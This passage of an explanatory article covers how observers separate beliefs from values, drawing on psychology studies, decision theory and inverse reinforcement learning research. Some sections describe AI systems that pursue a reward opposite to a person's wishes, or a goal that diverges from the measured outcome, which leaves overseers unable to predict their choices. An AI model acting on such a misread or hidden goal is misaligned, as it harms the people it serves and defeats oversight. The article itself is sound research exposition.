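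An example with invented numbers shows another reason. Suppose the student values a Mexican lunch 10 points more than a Korean one, and loses 2 points to the effort of walking round the building to look, whatever he finds. The walk is worth it if he thinks the chance that the Mexican truck is there is above 20%. If the building is bigger and he loses 6 points to the walk, he needs to think the chance is above 60%.

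Both walks suggest that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. But they suggest different beliefs, because the longer walk makes sense only if he was fairly confident of finding Mexican food. That conclusion depends on how much he likes Mexican food. If it is worth 20 more to him than Korean food, a 30% chance of finding it is enough to justify the longer walk.

People's ratings followed this pattern. The animations fell into seven types, based on how many trucks were present and what the student did, such as going to look or turning back. Desire ratings differed between types but hardly at all within them, while belief ratings also changed with small differences in the layout. The full model's predictions showed a similar pattern, with three times as much variance within types for beliefs as for desires.

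This also means that the 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. Once Baker and colleagues accounted for the seven types, the model's predictions for the 73 individual animations had almost no remaining correlation with people's ratings of desire (0.07), so its fit came almost entirely from differences between the types.

Five other animations showed the student taking a route that no combination of beliefs and desires could justify, because the student could always have looked by a shorter route. These animations accounted for most of the largest disagreements between the model and people in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis left them out. The good fit therefore applies to behaviour that makes sense given some set of beliefs and desires, and is little evidence of how people interpret other behaviour.

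### Ignorance, taste or temptation

Participants in the food-truck studies had to rate the student's beliefs, so they couldn't overlook them. In one of three experiments, Evans and colleagues instead let people come up with a false belief themselves. That experiment used the map with the vegetarian café, the donut shops and the noodle shop.

In the first experiment, the 120 participants knew that the person had accurate knowledge, which ruled out false beliefs as an explanation. They first watched two walks that suggested the person preferred the café. One group then saw the person set off towards the café but stop at a donut shop on the way. The other group saw the person reach the café by a long route that avoided the donuts. Participants scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The first group gave the highest scores to the person having given in to temptation, and the second group to the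 person having avoided it. Both groups found it less plausible that the person wanted variety, or simply liked donuts or long walks.

In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and weren't told that the person knew the facts. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the walk that ended at the donut shop and 40 for the long route. Many now suggested a false belief. One participant wrote of the donut eater, who had passed up a nearer branch, "He did not know there was a closer location". Another thought that the person on the long route had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. False beliefs and simple preferences were both more common explanations than temptation. For each walk, people's three most common explanations were also the model's three highest-rated.

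So people do think of false beliefs without a prompt, at least when a closed shop on the map suggests one. Participants may have switched from citing temptation to citing ignorance because they no longer knew that the person was well informed. But the second experiment also dropped the earlier walks and asked for written explanations instead of scores, so it's impossible to say how much each change contributed.

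The third experiment tested whether people assume that someone's most frequent choice is their favorite. It used the earlier example of two walks to the donut shop and one to the café. Of the 50 participants, 54% inferred that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the split was 27 people to 23 and the stated margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. The usual formula for a 95% margin with 50 participants gives about 14 points, twice the stated margin. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café and had picked the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it.

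Even so, about half the participants didn't just count choices. They probably took temptation into account, as in the first experiment, so the result doesn't show how well people detect false beliefs.

### A bad plan by someone who knows the facts

A person can know everything relevant and still act against their own goal. Someone who locks themselves out may know that the door locks itself and that their keys are on the table, but fail to think of the keys before leaving. This is a mistaken plan rather than a mistaken belief. The person has no fact wrong, so telling them that the door locks itself wouldn't help.

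In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied whether onlookers can recognise a goal despite such mistakes. In their first experiment, 18 people watched a character in a maze try to reach one of three coloured gems. Locked doors blocked some of the gems, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the character heads for the red gem without collecting the other two keys, uses its only key on the first door, and gets stuck at the second.

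As soon as the first door opened, participants recognised that the character wanted the red gem, although they could see that the character would never reach it. A standard model using the Boltzmann rule instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, because yellow was now the only gem the character could reach without a key. That model plans all the way to the end, so it can't represent someone who wants a thing but makes it unreachable through lack of foresight.

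In Alanqary and colleagues' own model, people think only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. The model can also include slips in carrying out an action and temporary confusion about the goal. Its correlation with people's judgements across 16 animations was 0.87.

In a second experiment, 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the character produced "paer", people recognised an attempt at "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The new model again did well overall (0.86), although simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including slips of action.

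Unlike the food-truck studies, these experiments had right answers. The researchers designed each animation around a particular goal, and participants earned more for giving that goal a higher probability. Participants could find the goal without noticing that anything had gone wrong. When there was a mistake, 81% of participants noticed it in the maze and 70% in the spelling task. In the spelling task, they correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

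But participants rated what the character wanted, and those ratings can't show why they thought the plan had failed. In the model, the character knows the maze as well as the onlooker does, whereas a participant might have thought the character falsely believed that one key would open both doors. The experiments therefore show that people can recognize someone's goal despite a mistake, but not that they can tell a mistaken plan from a mistaken belief.

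The difference matters for vaccination too. A parent who wants their child vaccinated and knows the clinic's opening hours may keep putting off the appointment until the child is too old for the vaccine. An onlooker who thought the parent wrongly believed the vaccine was unsafe would offer information the parent already has.

### How people explain an opponent's choice

People in political arguments often say that an opponent "didn't know or didn't care", which is roughly the choice between a false belief and an unusual value. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) collected examples of the phrase from both sides of American politics and ran four studies, with 1,660 people in total, to find out which explanation people prefer.

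In the first study, 481 Americans rated how many liberals and how many conservatives fit 12 negative descriptions, from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Six of the descriptions were about unintelligence, such as being illogical or not appreciating facts, and six were about immorality, such as having bad intentions or not caring about others.

| Group rated | Unintelligent | Immoral |
|---|---|---|
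| Opponents | 4.44 | 3.67 |
| Own side | 2.75 | 2.46 |

Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern. Hartman and colleagues found it again when they told people in North Carolina how each side had voted on six constitutional amendments, and again in a representative national sample.

People more readily think their opponents are foolish than wicked, but they rate opponents below their own side on both intelligence and morality. The result also depends on how researchers ask. Hartman and colleagues cite an earlier poll that asked people to compare their opponents with the average American. In that poll, 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than average and 36% called them less intelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47% and 38%. Hartman warned in PsyPost's *Democrats and Republicans see each other as more stupid than evil* (2022) that the difference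 may disappear or reverse on particular issues.

Unintelligence is also a poor proxy for false belief. Intelligent people can be misinformed, and someone who thinks an opponent is stupid may never ask which fact the opponent has got wrong.

Fonseca, Pereira and Barros (2021), in *Portuguese parental beliefs and attitudes towards vaccination*, asked more directly about beliefs by inviting parents to explain in their own words why some people refuse recommended vaccines for their children. Parents could give more than one reason. Of the 860 who answered and would vaccinate another child themselves, 65% mentioned a lack of information or a perceived lack of rigorous research, 30% conspiracy beliefs, 18% fear of the consequences, and only 5% irresponsibility. These parents mostly explained refusal by what refusers believe, unlike the people in Ghana who said that others call such caregivers "wicked"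 or "lazy".

The 26 parents who would not vaccinate another child answered the same question differently. Fear was their most common explanation, at 58%, followed by conspiracy-type beliefs at 38% and doubts about whether vaccines work at 35%. These percentages are rough because the group was so small, and the question was about other people's reasons, not their own. Parents in Konya, Türkiye, who had refused vaccines gave their own reasons. According to *Childhood Vaccine Refusal*, 88% said vaccines are not safe, 66% distrusted vaccines made abroad, and 22% said a health professional had advised them not to vaccinate.

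The two countries and the two ways of asking differ too much for a close comparison, but the answers suggest that outsiders can be right that a belief is involved and wrong about which one. Saying that parents lack information poorly describes those who have a specific fear or are following a nurse's advice. However, self-reports can't rule out the possibility that some parents are indifferent.

### Does the skill carry over to real disputes?

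None of these studies tested the same people on both simple scenes and real disputes, so there is no direct answer. The scenes leave out much of what makes disputes hard. Participants watching the student could see the whole campus, and the shading showed them exactly what he could see. He had three possible lunches, and one look behind the building was enough to correct his mistake. An onlooker rarely knows what a parent has read or heard about a vaccine, or whom the parent trusts, and the parent can't correct a mistaken belief about it with one look.

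Onlookers in a dispute may also be wrong about the facts. Hartman and colleagues draw on the theory of naive realism, which holds that people take their own view to be objective and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be missing something. Someone who reasons this way will attribute false beliefs to opponents whether or not the opponents are mistaken. Parents who vaccinate their children may often be right that refusers lack information, but this doesn't show that they are good at telling mistaken beliefs from unusual desires, because refusers could explain vaccination the same way.

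An onlooker with a false belief can also misjudge people who know the facts. Suppose someone believes that a vaccine seriously harms 1 child in 20 and assumes every parent believes it too. With the numbers from the earlier vaccine example, a caring parent with that belief would almost never vaccinate, while an indifferent one would do so about 20% of the time. If the onlooker is at first 95% confident that a parent cares and then sees the parent vaccinate, that confidence falls to practically zero. This is Observer A's mistake with the two sides reversed. It may help explain why some non-vaccinating parents think vaccinating parents take less care of their children.

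People sometimes judge their political opponents' values too harshly, according to a study reported in Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*. A model trained to agree with such judgements would learn the same bias, and its agreement with people would look like success.

Baker and colleagues suggest that walking to get food is an ancient activity that people may plan well and understand well in others. They worry that in other areas, onlookers may keep assuming that behaviour is rational when it isn't. Onlookers might then invent a false belief or an odd desire to explain a choice that came from habit or a poorly considered plan.

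A better test would use real parents. Researchers could measure what the parents believe, what they care about and what stopped them from vaccinating. They could then describe only the parents' behaviour to people on both sides of the dispute and count how often each side identifies the reason correctly.

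## Can behaviour alone show whether the belief or the value is unusual?

No, an observer can watch everything a person does and still be unable to tell an unusual belief from an unusual value, unless it assumes something about how the person's beliefs, values and mistakes lead to actions. This is called an identifiability problem, because even unlimited data of the same kind would not single out one answer. The people who watched the food-truck animations did separate the student's beliefs from his desires, so they must have made such assumptions.

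### Different numbers, same product

In the earlier vaccine example, a parent's gain from vaccinating was w(d − q − h) − c. If b stands for d − q − h, the overall reduction in risk the parent expects, the gain is wb − c. The choice depends on w and b only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the choice the same.

Suppose Ana has w = 1,000 and b = 0.004, and Lena has w = 2,000 and b = 0.002. Lena cares twice as much about her child's health and has half as much faith in the vaccine. Each would accept at most 4 units of trouble to get her child vaccinated. The table shows how much trouble each would accept in other situations.

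| What the observer watches | Ana | Lena | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same decision, with the clinic at any distance | 4 | 4 | No |
| A new version that each thinks is twice as protective | 8 | 8 | No |
| A car seat that both think lowers the risk of an equally serious injury by 0.003 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| The vaccine, after both accept an official figure of 0.006 for b | 6 | 12 | Yes |
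| A bet that pays 500 times the value of b that a trial finds | 2 | 1 | Yes |

In each of the last three rows, the observer knows something besides the behaviour. In the first of these, it knows what both parents believe about the car seat, and that they mind an injury as much as an illness. In the second, it knows that they believed the official figure. In the third, it knows that the winnings are worth the same to both of them, whatever the trial finds.

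A mistake about one particular danger causes the same difficulty. If one parent thinks harm from the vaccine is 5,000 times as likely as it really is, and another knows the true risk but minds that harm 5,000 times as much, they will make exactly the same choices.

The sign of the product is informative if the observer assumes something about w. If a parent refuses a vaccine that is free and takes no effort to get, wb is negative. If the observer assumes that parents don't want their children to be ill, b must be negative, so this parent thinks the vaccine does more harm than good. But the refusal also fits a parent with accurate beliefs who wants the child to be ill. Hardly anyone would believe that explanation, but the refusal is no evidence against it.

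### The wife's insurance

Decision theorists have long tried to work out people's beliefs from bets. In an essay written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a method that starts with a proposition the person doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not. He uses bets on it to measure how much the person values various prizes, then uses those prizes to measure the person's other beliefs. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions under which someone's choices fit expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

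Savage's single answer depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. If its worth depends on the state of the world, economists say the person has state-dependent utility. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann. A paralysed man may recover within a year. His wife values extra money more if he recovers, because they can spend it together. She has no preference between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

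Let m be how many times as much she values a dollar if he recovers. Buying the policy gains her $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses her $10,000 if he recovers, so her indifference means that

P(paralysed) × 90,000 = P(recovers) × m × 10,000

Her belief then depends on m:

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he doesn't | Her probability that he stays paralysed |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 5% |
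| The same | 10% |
| Three times as much | 25% |
| Nine times as much | 50% |

Offering her other policies wouldn't help, as Tsakas shows in a short proof. Suppose μ(s) is her real probability for state s and u(s) is the value to her of what she gets in that state. We can replace μ(s) with any other probability μ′(s), as long as neither is zero, and replace u(s) with u(s) × μ(s)/μ′(s). Multiplying the new probability by the new value still gives μ(s) × u(s), so every possible bet has the same expected utility as before. A complete record of her choices among bets would therefore fit both the original probabilities and values and the new ones.

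Savage wrote to Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Karni (2008) is less willing to accept it, arguing in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that treating a prize as equally valuable in every state is only a convention, since Savage's conditions don't imply it and no choice could refute it. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), choices can show whether some description with constant values fits a person, but other data are needed to tell whether that description is true.

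The difficulty is partly specific to expected utility. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that when people depart from expected utility in how they deal with ambiguity, their choices often identify both their beliefs and their values. To use this result, an observer would first have to know that a person departs from expected utility in one of those ways.

### The principle of charity

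Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could begin to understand a stranger. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that the stranger is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, because there is no other way to start. This assumption is called the principle of charity, and David Lewis extended it to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. Roughly, he held that an interpreter should attribute to people the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had in their position, and that these should make their actions reasonable.

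When a parent refuses a safe vaccine, an observer can't be charitable about both the parent's beliefs and the parent's desires. If it assumes the parent's beliefs are true, it has to attribute an unusual value, as Observer A did. If it assumes the parent wants what most parents want, it has to attribute a false belief.

Lewis's version offers a way to choose between the two explanations. Someone who had read what this parent has read, and trusted the same people, might well think the vaccine dangerous. Far fewer experiences would make someone stop caring about their child. This favours the false belief as the explanation, but the observer needs to know what the parent has read and whom they trust, which the refusal alone doesn't show.

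Charity works like a prior probability. It can help an observer choose between explanations when the evidence leaves the choice open, but if the charitable assumption is wrong, watching for longer may not correct it, as with Ben's anchovies. An observer that is always charitable about desires will misread the rare person whose desires are unusual. It will also carry its own errors into its interpretations, because it uses its own beliefs as the standard.

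### Any reward fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's skills, biases, lapses of memory and false beliefs. Together they produce the policy π, so p(R) = π. To find out what the person wants, the observer has to split π back into p and R.

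Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly. The observer can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing more by watching them.

Even so, every possible reward function R fits, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π. The paper then describes three extreme pairs of planner and reward function, which the table applies to a parent who refuses a vaccine. The last row gives a more sensible pair for comparison.

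| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always does what the person does | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and refuses anyway |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to refuse for its own sake, and is perfectly rational |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates refusing, and always does what they hate |
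| Plans sensibly, but from a false belief | High for a healthy child | Cares about the child and is mistaken about the vaccine |

All four predict the same behaviour. The perfectly rational parent in the second row resembles the parent an observer infers when it attaches reward to the vaccine itself.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

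1. Any pair that fits is also a way to produce the behaviour, since a program only has to feed R into p. The shortest description of the behaviour therefore can't be much longer than the shortest description of any pair that fits.
2. Each extreme pair needs only the behaviour plus a short recipe, such as "reward whatever the person does".
3. Each extreme pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
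4. Every pair has an opposite, which replaces R with −R and changes the planner to cancel this out. Two extra minus signs add very little length.

The fourth step also applies to the correct pair. An AI system therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite, and if it pursued the opposite, it would do as much damage as possible.

An appendix to the paper gives a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two explanations give her opposite values and opposite beliefs but lead to the same action here. Watching her play when she knew his cards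 would help tell the explanations apart, and so would seeing how she calculated her chances.

The claim that the correct pair is more complex than the extreme ones is less secure, and Mindermann and Armstrong call it a conjecture. They argue that a correct pair would have to contain a huge amount of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple way of deriving what people want from what they do.

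These arguments show that the correct pair is complicated, but behaviour is complicated too, and the correct pair could still be the shortest way to produce it. The extreme pairs might then be much less likely, even though they are almost as short. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where a "law" that just lists everything that happens is nearly as short as the shortest theory. But physicists can be satisfied with a theory that predicts well, whereas an AI system that acts on R needs the right division between what someone wants and how they go wrong, which good predictions don't guarantee.

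### What the result leaves open

Despite this result, an observer can still predict what people will do, since every fitting pair gives the same predictions. Some explanations may still be more plausible than others. Observations are also useful, because once an observer adds a suitable assumption, they can rule out a great many explanations, as they did in the noodle-shop example.

The result means that no inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method can work from behaviour alone, however much data or computing power it has. Methods that seem to do so already contain an assumption, such as the Boltzmann rule. Mindermann and Armstrong show that, if nothing restricts the planner, a system that acts for a person by maximising a reward that fits their behaviour could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

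People judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation.

### Bob the smoker

Real cases can be hard even without extreme planners. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or he may think he would start again whatever he did. In either case he might not value smoking, but the theory that he does predicts his choices well across a wide range of imaginary situations.

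Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. They would expect an AI system that helps Bob not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, but a system that relied on the theory that best predicts his behaviour might do so.

People usually explain a case like Bob's by drawing on what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think this knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption. Some people would also reject their description and say that Bob does value smoking and merely wishes he didn't. More data about when Bob smokes won't settle this, because both sides can accept all of it and still disagree about what should count as his values.

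One proposal is to give more weight to choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period. If Bob talked to a doctor, spent a month without cigarettes and then decided to quit, his decision would count for more than his daily habit. This proposal assumes that reflection reveals values, which seems reasonable but can fail, because someone in denial may reflect for a long time without giving up the false belief.

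### Assuming what counts as a mistake

Mindermann and Armstrong propose giving the observer "normative assumptions", which are claims about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that it couldn't learn from behaviour. Even a modest assumption can help a lot. If the observer assumes that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, it can reject the idea that the parent always does what they hate.

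Choosing these assumptions is harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other side.

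The same disagreement can arise over vaccination, even between observers with identical records of what refusers do. An observer that counts omission bias as an error will conclude that some refusers want to vaccinate but reason badly, while one that counts it as a moral view will conclude that they are acting on their values.

### Learning people's mistakes from many tasks

An observer could also try to learn a person's typical mistakes from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later but overestimated it.

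Behaviour in a single task can't show whether the person has an unusual belief or an unusual value. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so a habit of underestimating work shows up repeatedly. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always pursues a reward R behaves the same in every task as someone who always avoids its opposite, −R. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly.

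The test used 12 simulated travellers, who moved around small grids where seven squares gave or took away points. Some travellers were impatient or looked only a few steps ahead. Four had false beliefs about how reliably their moves would work; two were overconfident and two were underconfident. In most of the methods, a neural network learned how the traveller planned, and the program then searched for the rewards that best explained the route. The table shows the points a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

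| What the observer assumes | All 12 travellers | The four with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller plans perfectly | 67% | 67% |
| The traveller follows the Boltzmann rule | 80% | 80% |
| Same planning in every task, and some known rewards | 90% | 85% |
| Same planning in every task, and nearly perfect planning | 86% | 88% |
| Same planning in every task, and nothing else | 3% | 3% |

(The averages for the four travellers come from the paper's separate results for each one.)

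The last row shows how much the result depends on the extra assumption. The program had the same data as in the row above, but it recovered almost nothing of value when its neural network didn't begin by learning to imitate a perfect planner.

Learning the traveller's mistakes helped on average, but the neural networks were imprecise planners. For a traveller who planned perfectly, an exact planning method scored 98%, while the version with known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses outweigh the benefit of learning the mistakes, at least with the networks they used. The exact method scored only 9% with two of the noisier travellers, though.

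All the travellers were simulated, so the study doesn't show that real people make the same mistakes from one task to the next. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that they do, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. A parent who is well informed about car seats and food may be badly misinformed about one vaccine. An observer that learned from the parent's other decisions would then wrongly trust their beliefs about the vaccine.

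### Asking people what they believe

The most obvious remedy is to ask people what they believe. If a parent says that the vaccine harms 1 child in 20, the observer has evidence about b that doesn't depend on w. Asking Bob a few questions about the health risks could help show whether he is in denial.

Answers are also behaviour, however, and a person may answer to please the listener or avoid an argument. An observer who relies on answers assumes that people mostly say what they think. This assumption is often reasonable, and it is much weaker than assuming that people's beliefs are true.

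Researchers sometimes pay people for accurate answers to discourage careless or dishonest ones. But Tsakas points out that nearly all the standard methods for measuring beliefs rely on money being worth the same to a person whatever the outcome. If a researcher pays the paralysed man's wife for an accurate prediction, she may overstate his chance of recovery, because she would value the money more if he recovered. People are especially likely to have such reasons to misreport their beliefs when the question is about something that matters to them, such as a child's health.

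Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a proxy, which is something related that the person has no separate reason to care about. Suppose the husband joins a trial of a promising drug. The wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which one he gets. A researcher offers her bets about whether he got the drug. Some of the bets count only if he recovers, and the others count only if he doesn't. Within each bet that counts, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so it doesn't matter that she values money more if he recovers.

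With invented numbers, suppose the bets show that she would be 60% sure he had taken the drug if he recovered, and 30% sure if he stayed paralysed. Let r be her overall probability that he recovers. These beliefs have to average out to the 50% she started with:

0.6r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 2/3, so her probability that he would recover on the placebo is 0.4 × (2/3) / 0.5, or 53%, the same as before the trial came up.

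The method fails if she cares about the drug for some other reason, such as its side effects. It also fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference to his recovery, and it gives the wrong answer if she privately doubts the 50% figure. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, which also replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

### Watching people after they learn something

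Giving people new information can reveal that a false belief was affecting their decisions, as the Czech trial showed. But it doesn't always separate beliefs from values.

Suppose two wives in the position Tsakas describes would each pay at most $10,000 for the insurance. The first thinks her husband has a 10% chance of staying paralysed and values money equally whether or not he recovers. The second thinks the chance is 25% and values money three times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't. The table shows the most each would pay after two kinds of news.

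| What they learn | First wife | Second wife |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A test result that is three times as likely if he will stay paralysed | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A doctor's estimate of 50%, which both accept | $50,000 | $25,000 |

The test result multiplies each wife's odds by three, so they still behave identically. They would do so after any number of test results, provided the wives agreed on how strong each result was as evidence. The doctor's estimate does let the observer tell them apart, because the observer now knows what both wives believe, and the remaining difference in what they would pay can only come from their values.

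An observer might give accurate information about a vaccine to a parent who has refused it. To interpret what the parent does next, the observer has to know whether the parent believes the information. If the parent then agrees to the vaccine, a mistaken belief was probably the reason for the refusal, although kindness, pressure or a reminder might also explain the change. If the parent still refuses, the observer learns much less, because the parent may distrust the source or have another reason to refuse.

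Karni's theory uses richer data: a person's ranking of whole plans. Each plan specifies what the person would do after each possible piece of news, such as which diet and insurance policy they would choose after each possible result of a cholesterol test. The plans include actions that can change what happens as well as bets on it. In his theory, these rankings identify a single set of beliefs, even for people who value money differently in sickness and in health. But few people state preferences among so many detailed plans, so an observer who only watches daily life would not have these data.

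### Predicting an AI agent

Researchers studying AI agents face a related problem, because they can see what an agent does but not its world model, the picture of causes and effects that guides its decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an agent's past behaviour can predict its decisions in a new environment. They assume that the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, that researchers can measure its goals, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where they observed it. These assumptions make the task far easier than inferring the values of a person with false beliefs.

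In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. They describe two world models that fit all the data equally well. They then imagine patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The table gives the average outcome each model predicts, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Situation | World model | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
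|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Patients on the second drug | First model | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Patients on the second drug | Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

The system's behaviour with the original patients can't show which model it has, so researchers can't tell which treatment it would choose for the new ones. But the behaviour does narrow the possible range of the advantage that the system sees in treatment B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule a decision out, and Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this happens for changes that fix a variable at a known value. If the system learns only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, researchers can't rule out any decision.

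Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even in the original environment. By one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never show that the system believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

They also relax the assumption that researchers know the system's goal. Suppose it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. The range for treatment B's advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If researchers know nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured outcome, the range is again −1 to 1, and they can learn nothing from the system's past behaviour about which treatment it would choose.

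## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong beliefs?

An observer with the wrong behavioural model can become very confident in a wrong conclusion about someone's values. Steinhardt and Evans show this with a simulated student, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Working on it takes 1 unit of effort, finishing it earns her a reward R, and each day of delay lowers that reward very slightly. Alice waits until the last possible day, whereas a fully rational student would write the paper on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting.

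Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers. The first assumed that Alice plans perfectly apart from random noise. After she had put off writing a paper for six days, it was very confident that R was below 1, meaning that the paper mattered less to her than the effort of writing it. When she then wrote it, this observer explained all her choices as very noisy, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. The second observer also considered that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, who gives too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

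### A misread deadline

A false belief can cause the same error. Suppose Alice has misread the deadline and thinks she has another month, and an observer starts out undecided about whether she cares. If she cares and knows the deadline, there is a 40% chance that she puts off the work on any given day. If she doesn't care, or has misread the deadline, the chance is 90%.

After six days of waiting, an observer that assumes she knows the deadline puts the probability that she cares at 0.8%, and the figure keeps falling. An observer that allows a 10% chance that she misread the deadline puts it at 9.7%, and its estimate stays above 9% however long she waits. If this second observer then learns that she had the wrong date, its estimate returns to 50%, because someone with the wrong date would have waited whether or not she cared.

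An observer that uses the Boltzmann rule can also go wrong when someone doesn't look far enough ahead. In one simulation in *Human irrationality*, a person looked no more than four steps ahead, so they went to a poor reward at the bottom of a grid without noticing a better one at the top. The observer concluded that the bottom reward couldn't be much worse than the top one.

### Two functions from rewards to behaviour

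These examples raise the question of which wrong assumptions an observer can get away with. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer it mathematically. They treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Call the observer's model f and the process that really produces the person's behaviour g. A person with the reward function R* then follows the policy g(R*), and the observer looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy according to its own model:

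f(R′) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, the observer's model is misspecified. Skalse and Abate call f robust to this misspecification if every R′ that solves the equation is equivalent to R*. (They also require that f could explain any behaviour that g produces, and that the observer would get an equivalent answer if f were correct.) They use two standards of equivalence:

- Two reward functions have the same best policies.
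- Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst.

The second standard is stricter. It matters because a real system may not find the best policy and must then rank the others correctly.

The analysis assumes unlimited data, so the observer knows the person's policy exactly. Any remaining error comes from the behavioural model or from different rewards that produce the same behaviour.

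### Getting the noise level wrong

An observer that uses the Boltzmann rule can assume the wrong value of α, the number that sets how reliably people choose the better option, and still rank their preferences correctly. Suppose someone with α = 2 prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, and so chooses tea 88% of the time. An observer that assumes α = 1 infers a preference of 2 units. It also doubles every other preference, so their order stays the same.

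Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only mistake a Boltzmann observer can make and still be guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. If the observer only needs to find the best policies, it can do so for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. For instance, the person could choose the best action 60% of the time and otherwise pick at random. An observer that assumes people always choose perfectly loses both guarantees if that assumption is at all wrong.

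In the earlier vaccine example, changing α from 1 to 0.5 raised Observer A's probability that the parent cared from 1% to 36%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Observer A saw only one refusal and considered only two fixed values for the weight on the child's health, whereas the theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size.

### Getting the person's beliefs wrong

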